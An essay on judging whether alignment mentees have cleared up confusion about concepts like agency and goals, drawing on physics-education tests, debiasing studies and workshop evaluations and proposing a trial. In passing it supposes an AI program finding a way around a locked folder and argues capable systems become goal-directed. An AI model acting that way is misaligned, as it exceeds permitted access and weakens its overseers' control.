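A mentee who can explain an idea to someone outside the field, such as a swimming teacher, may still be too confused to do research with it. The mentor can't rely on how confident the mentee feels, and nobody seems to have published a test of skill at deconfusion. The nearest thing to a checklist is Shimi's six examples of what confusion is like. He meant them to explain the word, not to assess anyone, but a mentor can turn each into a question.

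### Six symptoms

Asking a mentee "Are you confused about agency?" isn't very useful, because confused people often have only a nagging feeling that something is wrong. The table suggests a more specific question for each of Shimi's symptoms, with invented answers from a mentee before and after clearing up the confusion.

| Symptom | What the mentor can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Ask about the same case on two different days | Monday: "A chess program wants to win." Thursday: "It doesn't want anything. It never asks for a game." | "During a game, it picks moves that lead to a win. It does nothing to bring games about." |
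| Too many threads | Ask what makes something an agent | "It plans, it learns, it has a self, it resists being stopped…" | "To predict whether it will get round an obstacle, I only need to know if it picks actions by their likely results." |
| Shifting meanings | Ask for the argument again without the word "goal" | "Everything has a goal, and things with goals resist being switched off, so everything will resist." | "I can describe anything as aiming at something. Only a thing that compares outcomes could have a reason to resist." |
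| Intuitions that cover few cases | Ask about an ant colony | "People are agents and rocks aren't. I've no idea about ants." | "The colony is an agent for my purpose, because it finds a new route when I block the trail. One ant may not be." |
| Disagreements without a crux | Listen to the mentee argue about whether an AI assistant is an agent | An hour of "it only predicts text" and "but it makes plans" | "We disagree about whether it will go back to booking the flight if I interrupt it. Let's try." |
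| Inadequate language | Ask what the existing words fail to distinguish | "'Goal' feels wrong for a company." | "I need one word for what the founders wrote down and another for what gets people promoted." |

A mentor has to keep notes to notice incoherence, because each answer sounds reasonable on the day. Both of the mentee's answers about the chess program contain something true. Withdrawing Thursday's answer would have made the mentee consistent, but they would have lost the observation that the program never looks for a game. That observation matters to anyone worried about systems that act without being asked.

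Shimi compares being confused to not knowing how to write a function, a piece of a program that turns inputs into outputs. Someone with too many threads is like a programmer who knows the right output for many inputs but can only write a list of special cases, which won't handle a new input. Two people whose disagreement has no crux are like programmers who can't name an input for which they want different outputs. A mentor can therefore ask two people stuck in an argument about agency to describe one system whose behavior they would predict differently.

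Counting a mentee's symptoms of confusion would be a mistake. As Shimi points out, stating a confusion clearly is part of clearing it up. A mentee who starts the month with "I think I understand goals" and ends it with "I use 'goal' for two different things and can't define either" has more symptoms than before, but is less confused. A mentee could also get rid of nearly all the symptoms by deciding that only humans are agents. That view is consistent and gives an answer in every case, but it doesn't help anyone predict what an AI system will do.

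### Does the account fit, and does it help?

Shimi also suggests how to judge the results of deconfusion. A handle should be accurate, meaning that it fits the intuitions it started from, and it should help with its application.

Before trying to define "agent", a mentee can write down whether each of twelve cases counts as one, then use these verdicts to check the definition's accuracy. If the definition agrees with nine verdicts, the mentee has to change either the verdict or the definition for each of the other three, and give a reason. A perfect match isn't the aim, because a list of the twelve verdicts would match them all but give no answer about a thirteenth case.

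Whether a definition is useful depends on what the mentee wants it for. Suppose an office wants to know which of its programs someone should monitor over the weekend. The definition "An agent picks actions by their predicted results" helps, because a program that does this might find a way around a locked folder, while one that prints the payroll every Friday won't. "An agent is a system with autonomy" doesn't help, because the office would still have to work out which programs have autonomy.

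Shimi judges a language by whether people can use it to build the handles that motivated it. A mentee might introduce "system", "boundary" and "influence" to define "agent". If the definition turns out to be "a system that influences things outside its boundary to get what it wants", the language has failed, because "wants" was the difficult part and the new terms don't replace it. Shimi judges translations similarly, by the handles they provide.

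He argues that these criteria make deconfusion easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. People may still disagree about whether a handle is accurate or useful, but they are at least arguing about something fixed. This seems right only when the application is demanding, because a mentee who only wants to satisfy their curiosity can hardly be wrong about whether they have done so.

### How physics teachers measure understanding

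Researchers in physics education have spent decades measuring whether students understand a concept or have only learned to use the word. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The participants could not use pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

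The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted the problems in nearly the same way when asked to do it again. But the undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on slopes or things that rotate, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical law that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer over their first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. The undergraduates' consistency is a reason for caution about the first row of the table, because a mentee can give the same answer every week and still be grouping things by how they look.

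In a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the relevant laws varied separately. One novice labelled a pile of two problems "Conservation of Energy", which sounds like an expert's category. Both problems mentioned energy, but solving them mainly required the conservation of momentum, so anyone who had read only the label would have overrated this student.

These studies were small, and the second describes single individuals at each level. Mason and Singh later used some of the original problems with three introductory classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, and their results contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they treat sorting by principle as one of several proxies for expertise. That seems sensible, even though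 Schoenfeld's students also sorted more like experts after his course.

A mentor can give a mentee a dozen short descriptions of systems, some with misleading wording, and ask which systems are agents. One could be a "goal tracker" app that only stores a list of its owner's ambitions. Another could be a robot that tries a second door when the first is locked, described without words like "goal" or "want". A mentee who counts the app as an agent but not the robot is probably sorting by vocabulary. The mentor can see this without a definition of "agent".

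Multiple-choice questions can also be revealing if each wrong answer corresponds to a particular mistake. *Mental Models and Formative Assessment* gives the example of asking children for 37 + 15. A child who answers 42 doesn't understand carrying, while one who answers 412 is treating each column as a separate sum. The teacher can then explain something different to each child.

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students understand Newton's idea of force. Its wrong answers are based on 28 common misconceptions, such as the belief that when two things collide, the heavier one exerts the greater force (the two forces are equal). Most physics professors thought the questions were too trivial to be informative until they saw how badly their own students did. In ordinary first-year physics classes at Arizona high schools,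 the average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. Random guessing would give 20%.

The test also showed that teachers' enthusiasm could be misleading. The Arizona teachers attended a six-week workshop on a method that one of the test's designers, Malcolm Wells, had used with great success. They enthusiastically reported that it had greatly improved their teaching. But when they used the method the following year, their students' scores were much the same as before, with clear improvement for only a couple of teachers. Without the test, the workshop would have looked like a success. Alignment programmes that rely on participants' praise can't rule out that they are making the same mistake.

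Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, mostly using this test. Since students started from different levels, he divided each course's average gain by the most it could have gained:

(score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

For the Arizona classes, this is (48 − 27) ÷ (100 − 27), or about 0.29. The 14 traditional courses in Hake's survey averaged 0.23, while the 48 courses in which students did activities and got immediate feedback from discussion averaged 0.48. Hake had asked teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledged that people are less likely to report small gains. This bias matters less for his question, whether interactive teaching *can* do much better, than it would for estimating how well the average course does. Results published up to 2014 confirmed the advantage of interactive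 teaching.

Even this test gives false positives. One of its designers interviewed 20 students and found that they fairly often chose the right answer for the wrong reason, but rarely chose the wrong answer when they understood the concept. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above about 80%. They also warn that students can memorise the answers. PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, lists work presented in 2017 on how false positives affect the test's validity, so researchers were still studying the problem 25 years later.

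### What a test for "goal" would need

To build a similar test for "goal", researchers would first have to interview newcomers and collect their mistakes. They would then write questions in everyday language, with each mistake as a tempting wrong answer, and interview more people to find out why they chose what they did. A question might look like this:

*Two programs behaved identically in every test. What follows?*

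- *They have the same goal.*
- *They will behave identically in new situations.*
- *Neither of these.*

The right answer is "neither". Someone who chooses the first option may think a goal is just a summary of past behaviour, and someone who chooses the second probably assumes the tests covered everything.

Most researchers could accept this question because the answer depends on what tests can show, not on any particular theory of goals. "Does a thermostat have a goal?" would be harder to grade because, as the puzzle cases showed, people who have thought carefully about thermostats disagree. If the test's designers marked "no" as correct, they would be measuring agreement with one school of thought. They could instead ask what follows from a stated definition, such as Flint's, but then a mentee could get full marks by applying other people's definitions.

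Hestenes and colleagues could mark answers wrong because physicists agree about Newtonian mechanics. Even so, they recommend respecting the wrong answers, since Galileo and even Newton firmly held some of the same beliefs. A test of "optimization" written today might mark wrong an answer that later turns out to be right.

There are also practical difficulties. More than 2,000 students took the force test before its designers published their results, whereas a round of MATS may have about 60 participants. *Mental Models and Formative Assessment* describes such tests as very costly to build, and says they may be less valid because learners can look up answers online. Even an excellent test of "goal" would show only whether someone had learned that concept, not whether they could clarify a new one.

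### When the mentee starts to sound like the mentor

Suppose a mentor thinks of a goal as a target set in Flint's sense. After three months, the mentee says, "A system's goal is the set of states it returns to when disturbed." This sounds clear to the mentor, but another mentor, who thinks having a goal requires internal search, would think the mentee has confused goals with stable equilibria.

This makes the six symptoms hard to interpret. A mentee who adopts the mentor's view wholesale will give consistent answers, because the mentor does. They will use the mentor's favourite distinctions and give the mentor's verdicts on ant colonies. They will no longer have disagreements with the mentor that lack a crux, because they will agree with the mentor about everything. All six symptoms could disappear without the mentee having clarified anything. If the mentor's view is right, the mentee is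 less confused, as Soares was after learning about infinity, but the mentor would see the same improvement if the view were wrong.

Jeremy Gillen, who was on Soares's team at MIRI, has described holding a clear and confident view that he later rejected. After the second round of MATS, he thought of language models as simulators, which imitate whoever might have written a text and have no goals of their own. He believed the danger could come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, so researchers could safely build superhuman helpers from language models if they added only a little further training. He presented this view publicly to people learning about alignment.

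Gillen now thinks he was wrong about capability. The language models of the time seemed useful without having goals, and he assumed the same would be true of future models that could do research. He came to believe that a system can't do superhuman work unless it chooses actions for their predicted results, because otherwise it couldn't deal with new obstacles. If so, limiting reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, since any system capable of the work must be goal-directed to some extent, however its developers trained it.

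Gillen's earlier view would have done well in the table. It was consistent, built around one idea, and easy for other people to apply. A mentor who also thought of language models as simulators would have had little reason to question it, and Gillen partly blames ideas that were common at the time. It would have been more useful to ask, "Would this still be true of a system that could do the research you want from it?"

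Gillen's later view may not be less confused than his earlier one. One commenter thought it was probably further from the truth and described its framing as typical of MIRI. Since Gillen had worked with MIRI, an outsider can't easily tell whether he cleared up a confusion or exchanged one group's ideas for another's.

Another commenter pointed out that "goal-directed" could mean pursuing one fixed goal everywhere, or being able to pursue goals but having different ones in different situations. The commenter thought that high capability implies only the ability to pursue goals, and that a single fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen largely accepted the distinction but replied that a system with changing goals is unstable, because research requires long-term goals, which give the system a reason to remove or combine any others that get in the way. By the end of the exchange,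 they had a specific question to disagree about, whether changing goals tend to merge into a fixed one, and having that question is better evidence of progress than Gillen's confidence in either view.

### How reliable mentors' ratings are

Nobody seems to have measured how well mentors judge deconfusion, but evidence from other kinds of research training is discouraging. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) compared what graduate students in science and engineering thought of their own skills with what their mentors thought of them. The students and mentors mostly named different strengths and weaknesses. When they named the same skill, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring.

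Feldon and colleagues also had independent raters score the students' written research proposals. In most categories, neither the mentors' opinions nor the students' own matched these scores more often than chance. The mentors may have seen abilities that don't show up in a proposal, so the scores don't prove them wrong. But a mentor who says "I can tell she's improved" should expect to need other evidence.

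It isn't clear whether mentees overrate or underrate themselves. According to *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students’ Research Skills*, undergraduates rated their own abilities higher than their faculty mentors rated them. But in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, mentors tended to rate participants higher than the participants rated themselves. Participants' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points out of 10 over the programme. The mentors rated them only once, halfway through, so the mentors' ratings can't measure improvement.

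Other supervisors do somewhat better, at least at agreeing with one another. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same employee's work, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For managers, it was 0.57. Earlier research put the overall figure at about 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. In clinical psychology training, a trainee's ratings from one placement poorly predicted the ratings a different supervisor gave them later.

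Agreement between mentors would not prove that a mentee is less confused. If two mentors share a mistaken theory of agency, they will probably agree about which mentees understand agency, and they will both be wrong.

### Proposed checks

Nobody seems to have tried the following proposed checks on deconfusion training. Each is meant to distinguish becoming less confused from learning to agree with the mentor.

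Judges from rival schools of thought could compare a mentee's work from before and after the training. Timmerman and colleagues studied graduate students' research skills by scoring changes in their written proposals over an academic year, and a mentor could do the same with short essays. Each of ten mentees writes a page on one confusing concept before the training and a page on another afterwards. Half get the concepts in the opposite order, in case one is easier. Before the judges read the essays, the mentor removes the dates and asks the mentees to replace technical terms with plain words.

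The judges should include someone who favours Flint's definition of optimization, someone who favours Hubinger's, and someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. They should pick the essay that makes it easier to tell what would count against its claims, whether or not they agree with it. If a judge picks the later essay in nine or ten of the ten pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Six out of ten would mean very little, because guessing would produce six or more 38% of the time. Even ten out of ten could mean only that the mentees had become better writers, so the mentor would ideally also collect essays from similar people who spent the same months doing something else.

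Unseen cases are most informative when the mentee's definition conflicts with the mentor's opinion. Suppose the mentor doesn't consider ant colonies agents, but the mentee's definition implies that they are. A third person asks the mentee in writing whether ant colonies are agents. If the mentee says "yes", or says "no" and admits that the definition needs to change, they are using the definition. If they say "no" without noticing the conflict, they may be relying on the mentor's opinion. The third person should choose the case, because the mentor is likely to choose one they have already mentioned to the mentee.

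**Predictions written down beforehand** can show whether a new concept helps. Suppose the mentee uses a new account of goal-directedness to predict how an AI agent will respond to 20 obstacles, such as a locked file or a contradictory instruction. A colleague who knows the agent but not the account predicts the same 20 responses. If the mentee gets 16 right and the colleague gets 15, the account has added little, however clear it sounds. This check works only for concepts that yield predictions about existing systems. A researcher trying to understand much more capable systems could fail it without being confused.

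**Delayed retests** show what the mentee retains after weekly conversations with the mentor end. In a retest three months after training on agency, the mentee could explain agency without notes and then spend an afternoon on a new concept, such as "trust", preferably one on which the mentor has published no opinion for the mentee to repeat. The new concept is needed because someone who has only learned the mentor's account of agency may still explain agency well.

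A mentor with no time to arrange any of this can put deliberate mistakes into their own arguments. For example, the mentor could write, "Everything a company does serves some purpose, so the company has a purpose," and ask for comments. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the purposes might belong to different employees and conflict with one another. The mentor should warn the mentee that some arguments will contain such mistakes, since otherwise a polite mentee may notice the flaw and say nothing. The mentor should also include some sound arguments, as when testing an AI model's criticism.

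## What studies of reasoning training show about transfer

A mentee who catches every deliberate mistake in a mentor's arguments may still overlook the same mistakes in their own research. Psychologists call the use of a trained skill on new problems transfer. An example of near transfer is a mentee who practises on definitions of "optimization" and finds a flaw in a definition of "agent" the same afternoon. If the same person clears up confusion about "trust" a year later while working with economists, that is far transfer. Nobody seems to have measured either for deconfusion, but psychologists have measured both for other kinds of reasoning.

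### What makes transfer near or far

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that a century of debate about far transfer was inconclusive because researchers compared unlike cases. They describe nine dimensions on which a test can be close to the training or far from it. The first three in the table concern what people transfer, and the other six concern where and when they use it. The table's examples apply each dimension to deconfusion.

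| Dimension | Close to the training | Far from the training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | One move, such as adding a backup thermostat | A general habit, such as asking which step of an argument a counterexample breaks |
| Change in performance | The mentee finds flaws faster | The mentee approaches problems differently |
| Memory demands | The mentor says which move to use | The mentee has to think of it |
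| Knowledge domain | Another definition of "optimization" | A concept from economics |
| Physical context | The same classroom | Another office |
| Time | The same day | A year later |
| Purpose | An exercise | The mentee's own research |
| Social context | With the same partner | Alone |
| Modality | Talking, as in the training | Writing a paper |

Research falls in the right-hand column in almost every row. Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to estimate a single effect for "far transfer", because a study can be far on one dimension and near on the rest. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but say that nobody has tested the critical conditions for many of the most important questions.

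### Twenty-five minutes on small samples

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample is usually a better guide to the whole. In one of their problems, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that Keith has judged the machines on a handful of tries.

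The first experiment tested 347 adults and high-school students from New Jersey. In the fullest version of the training, which took about 25 minutes, people read four pages about sampling, watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples. People who received this training used statistical ideas in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for people who received none, and they also used the ideas correctly more often.

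All three worked examples were about objectively measurable things, such as sports results, but people improved just as much on problems about lotteries and about personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college. This is transfer to a new knowledge domain, but it was near transfer in most other ways, because people took the test straight after the training and the instructions told them that the law of large numbers might help. That hint did little by itself, since people who got only a one-sentence definition of the law scored 44%. But it may have mattered more to people who had just learned how to use the law, as a hint did to Gick and Holyoak's students who had read about the general.

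In another experiment, the researchers removed the hint. They took 193 men from an introductory statistics course and telephoned half in the first week and half in the last, pretending to run a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical explanation is regression to the mean, since the winner has probably had an unusually good year. In the first week 16% gave this kind of explanation, and in the last week 37% did. On a question about batting averages, the figure rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues couldn't explain why.

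This is impressive evidence of transfer, because the students didn't know anyone was testing their statistics. But after a whole semester of teaching, 63% of them still didn't think of the statistical explanation for the rookies.

Noticing that the rule applies seems to have been the main difficulty. Fong and colleagues asked people why a diner who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on returning. Only 5% of students who had never taken statistics suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. When the diner instead couldn't read the menu and chose by dropping a pencil on it, 50% of such students mentioned luck. The pencil made more people think of chance, but it didn't improve the quality of their statistical answers.

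Longer training may have larger effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett report large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine, where students apply statistical rules to many different problems for years.

### Games, videos and a racing team

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested two ways of reducing cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The game prompted them to make biased choices, then showed them how biased those choices had been and gave them practice with feedback.

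The first experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game reduced overall bias scores by 46% immediately afterwards and by 35% eight weeks later, while the video reduced them by 19% and 20%. In a second experiment on three other biases, the game reduced scores by 24% after twelve weeks and the video by 19%.

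The video taught people to recognise and name the biases better than the game did, at least on the immediate test, but the game reduced the biases more. A mentor should therefore expect some mentees to explain "shifting meanings" well and still shift the meaning of "goal" halfway through an argument.

Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. In a later experiment by other researchers, people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though less so than people who played the games. Some of the training transferred within the test. The game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and eight weeks later they had also improved on three forms that it hadn't covered.

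In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) put the same game to a much harder test. They offered it to business students in Paris, who later had to solve a case in one of their ordinary classes. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

In the case, students run a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no apparent pattern. A second shows the races without failures. Comparing the two reveals that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold. Students have both graphs, but those who have already decided to race have little reason to compare them.

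The game used different material to teach players to look for evidence against a hypothesis. For example, a cook replaces butter, sugar and white flour with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the cook should bake the cake again with sugar and keep the other two changes.

Of 108 students who hadn't yet played the training game, 72% made the wrong choice, which was to race. Of 182 who had played it, an average of 18 days earlier, 59% did. According to the abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but these figures show a drop of about 13 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. That amounts to one better decision for every seven or eight students trained.

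The students had chosen when to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who played before the case scored slightly higher on a test of how readily people question an intuitive answer. But the difference in case results remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It was larger among students who played within three days before or after the case, at 48% compared with 73%. This result would be hard to explain if careful students had just signed up early.

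The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, randomly assigned some of its volunteer forecasters to a short training in probability. The trained volunteers predicted world events more accurately than the untrained ones. Forecasts were scored against what happened, so the result didn't depend on a teacher's judgment. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the transfer was far in time but near in purpose, because the volunteers had trained for the same task they later performed.

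### A semester of critical thinking

The largest lasting effect comes from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared critical-thinking classes with other philosophy classes, using a total of 397 students. The critical-thinking course targeted four errors, including inferring causes from correlations and continuing a bad project because of money already spent. The paper reports effects above 0.80 standard deviations, enough to put the average student on the course above roughly 79% of the comparison group. The effects lasted at least 16 months.

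Daily Nous' *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (2026) gives examples of the questions. In one, asked at the start and end of the course, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% over two years, and someone concludes that the law reduced it. A good student objects that crime might have fallen anyway. In another, asked 16 months later, a state introduces rules on water pollution, pollution stays the same, and someone concludes that the rules had no effect. Here the student has to see that pollution might have risen without the rules. A student who had only memorised "it might have fallen anyway" would get this wrong, so the question tests whether students understand the principle. But it is still a short written argument with a known flaw, much like the ones in the course.

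If students chose their own classes, as they usually do, those who chose critical thinking may have been more motivated to improve. Testing both groups beforehand helps account for differences in ability but not in motivation.

### What the reviews found

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic setting unlike the training. Of 52 candidates, 12 qualified, and only the study of the Paris business students tested transfer as the review strictly defined it. The review concluded that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

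Korteling and colleagues also suspected that the business students had learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses and were no less inclined to favour their own beliefs in general. That may be true, but a trick is worth learning if people use it unprompted in a new setting weeks later. Most of the moves in deconfusion training, such as scoring a definition on the opposite goal, are tricks in this sense. The 19% is the relative fall in bad decisions, and nobody can tell from it which students the training changed. The review also underrates the result by treating this figure as the share of students who showed transfer.

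A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), gives the best single estimate of how much improvement to expect. It covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials whose results could be combined, the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.39. This would put the average trained student above about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and the reviewers couldn't say whether the improvement carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

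In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the reviewers write that games worked better than lectures and that practice with immediate feedback seemed to matter most. They also say that training hardly reduced confirmation bias, which conflicts with the results from the detective game. That game may be unusually effective, or it may have taught the narrower skill that Korteling and colleagues suspected. Confirmation bias is the most worrying bias on the list for deconfusion, because a mentee who wants a definition to work will tend to look for cases that fit it.

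### Workshops on applied rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for reasoning and planning, is closer to the culture of alignment research than any of these courses. For its 2015 longitudinal study, CFAR surveyed people before a workshop and about a year later. The study relied on self-reports and had no control group.

Without a control group, regression to the mean could partly explain any improvement, because people may sign up for a self-improvement workshop when their lives are going unusually badly. As with AFFINE's seminar, participants may also praise a workshop because they enjoyed it.

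Low response rates add another uncertainty. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop, 70 answer a survey a year later, and 35 report a lasting benefit. That is half of those who replied, but the share of all attendees who would report one could be from 35% to 65%, depending on the 30 who didn't reply.

A student group in Cambridge ran a smaller version, with four 90-minute workshops based on CFAR's classes. Two or three months later, the organiser asked participants what they had retained, and about 85% replied. The workshop on disagreements taught several skills that a deconfusion mentor would want: replacing an overloaded word with a definition, restating the other person's view until they accept it, and finding the belief that would change one's mind. The organiser judged that four of its six participants had benefited in the long run, two of them strongly. One of those two reported noticing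 overloaded words without trying, mostly when thinking alone.

With only six participants and ratings made by the organiser, the results can't establish that the workshop worked. The habits that stuck were short and had a clear trigger, such as "when I'm confused by what someone says, I paraphrase it". Few participants practised afterwards. The exercise closest to deconfusion, making vague statements precise, went worst because the organiser's prompts were too vague for people to know what to do.

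### What to expect from deconfusion training

In nearly all these studies, teachers taught a known rule and scored people against a known answer. Some deconfusion training is similar. A mentor can teach mentees to look for a word that changes meaning or to try the backup-thermostat move, and others can check whether the mentees did it correctly.

Nothing in the studies resembles choosing which confusion to work on or finding a new distinction. Even the checkable parts of deconfusion may transfer less well than the law of large numbers. Fong and colleagues chose problems that some people could solve without training, and warned that brief training might not help with harder ones. They also found that people were much more likely to use statistics when a problem made the role of chance obvious, for example by having a diner pick a dish by dropping a pencil on the menu. An argument about agents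 contains no similar cue that "goal" has two meanings.

But mentees get far more training than most of these participants did. Wentworth's six-week course took at least 24 hours, while the detective game took about one. People who apply for such courses also want to learn.

A reasonable guess from this evidence is that good training would improve mentees' use of the moves they practised by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations on new problems a few weeks later. For clarifying an unfamiliar concept months later, the best guess is a smaller benefit, and no benefit would be unsurprising. These are guesses by analogy, which a trial could replace with measurements.

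### A trial of deconfusion training

The trial would randomly assign applicants to alignment programmes to one of two types of training, in groups of four. For ten weeks, half would do deconfusion exercises such as Builder/Breaker and the search for three new examples. The other half would spend the same hours reading, discussing and explaining existing research on the same concepts. This half would also need a mentor, because people who get ten weeks of a mentor's attention will probably write better than people who get none.

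Each mentor would lead one group of each type, following written lesson plans, so that an exceptional mentor would help both groups equally. Mentors who believe in the exercises might also use them with the other group, so someone should listen to recordings of a few sessions to check.

Before the training and three months after it, each participant would write an essay about a confusing concept that neither group had studied. Three judges from rival schools of thought would score the essays for clarity without knowing who wrote them, when they were written or what training the writer had received. To make this kind of scoring consistent, Fong and colleagues wrote a guide to borderline answers, and four people who scored the same 300 answers all agreed on 86% of them. Essays about concepts will probably produce less agreement.

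Fong and colleagues also included problems to which the law of large numbers did not apply, to see whether people would use it anyway. On a few problems, trained people did this slightly more often than untrained people, about 16% of the time compared with 10%. A trial of deconfusion needs similar traps, such as a clear concept like "prime number" among the muddled ones, to check whether trained people find conflicting meanings where there are none.

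The organisers could also borrow the business school's disguised test. Six months after the training, a researcher with no apparent connection to the trial would ask participants to comment on a short proposal in which a key word changes meaning. Participants would have to consent at the start to possible hidden tests, without being told when they might happen.

The number of participants needed depends mostly on the size of the effect the organisers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each of the trial's two groups needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people.

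1. Suppose the training really improves clarity by 0.4 standard deviations. Judges' disagreements will hide some of this. If any two judges' scores correlate at only 0.3, the average of three judges has a reliability of (3 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.3), or 0.56. The visible effect is 0.4 × √0.56, which is 0.3, and 15.7 ÷ 0.3² gives 174 people in each half.
2. The essays from before the training help, because they show who already wrote clearly. If scores before and after correlate at 0.4, the number needed falls by a factor of 1 − 0.4², to about 146.
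3. People who train together become more alike, so four of them provide less information than four strangers. With a correlation of 0.05 within groups, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.05, to about 168.
4. If 15% drop out, each half has to start with about 198.

The trial therefore needs roughly 400 people, or nearly seven rounds of a programme the size of MATS. A single round of 60, split into two halves, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, even before allowing for dropouts and group effects. That threshold is almost as large as the effect of the critical-thinking course, so a disappointing result from one round would be weak evidence that the training doesn't work.

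A cheaper first step would be to recruit 400 undergraduates in philosophy and mathematics for ten hours of exercises spread over a month. They could work on concepts from outside AI, so they wouldn't need to know the alignment literature. This would test whether the exercises help people handle unfamiliar concepts, though not whether a year with a mentor turns someone into a researcher.
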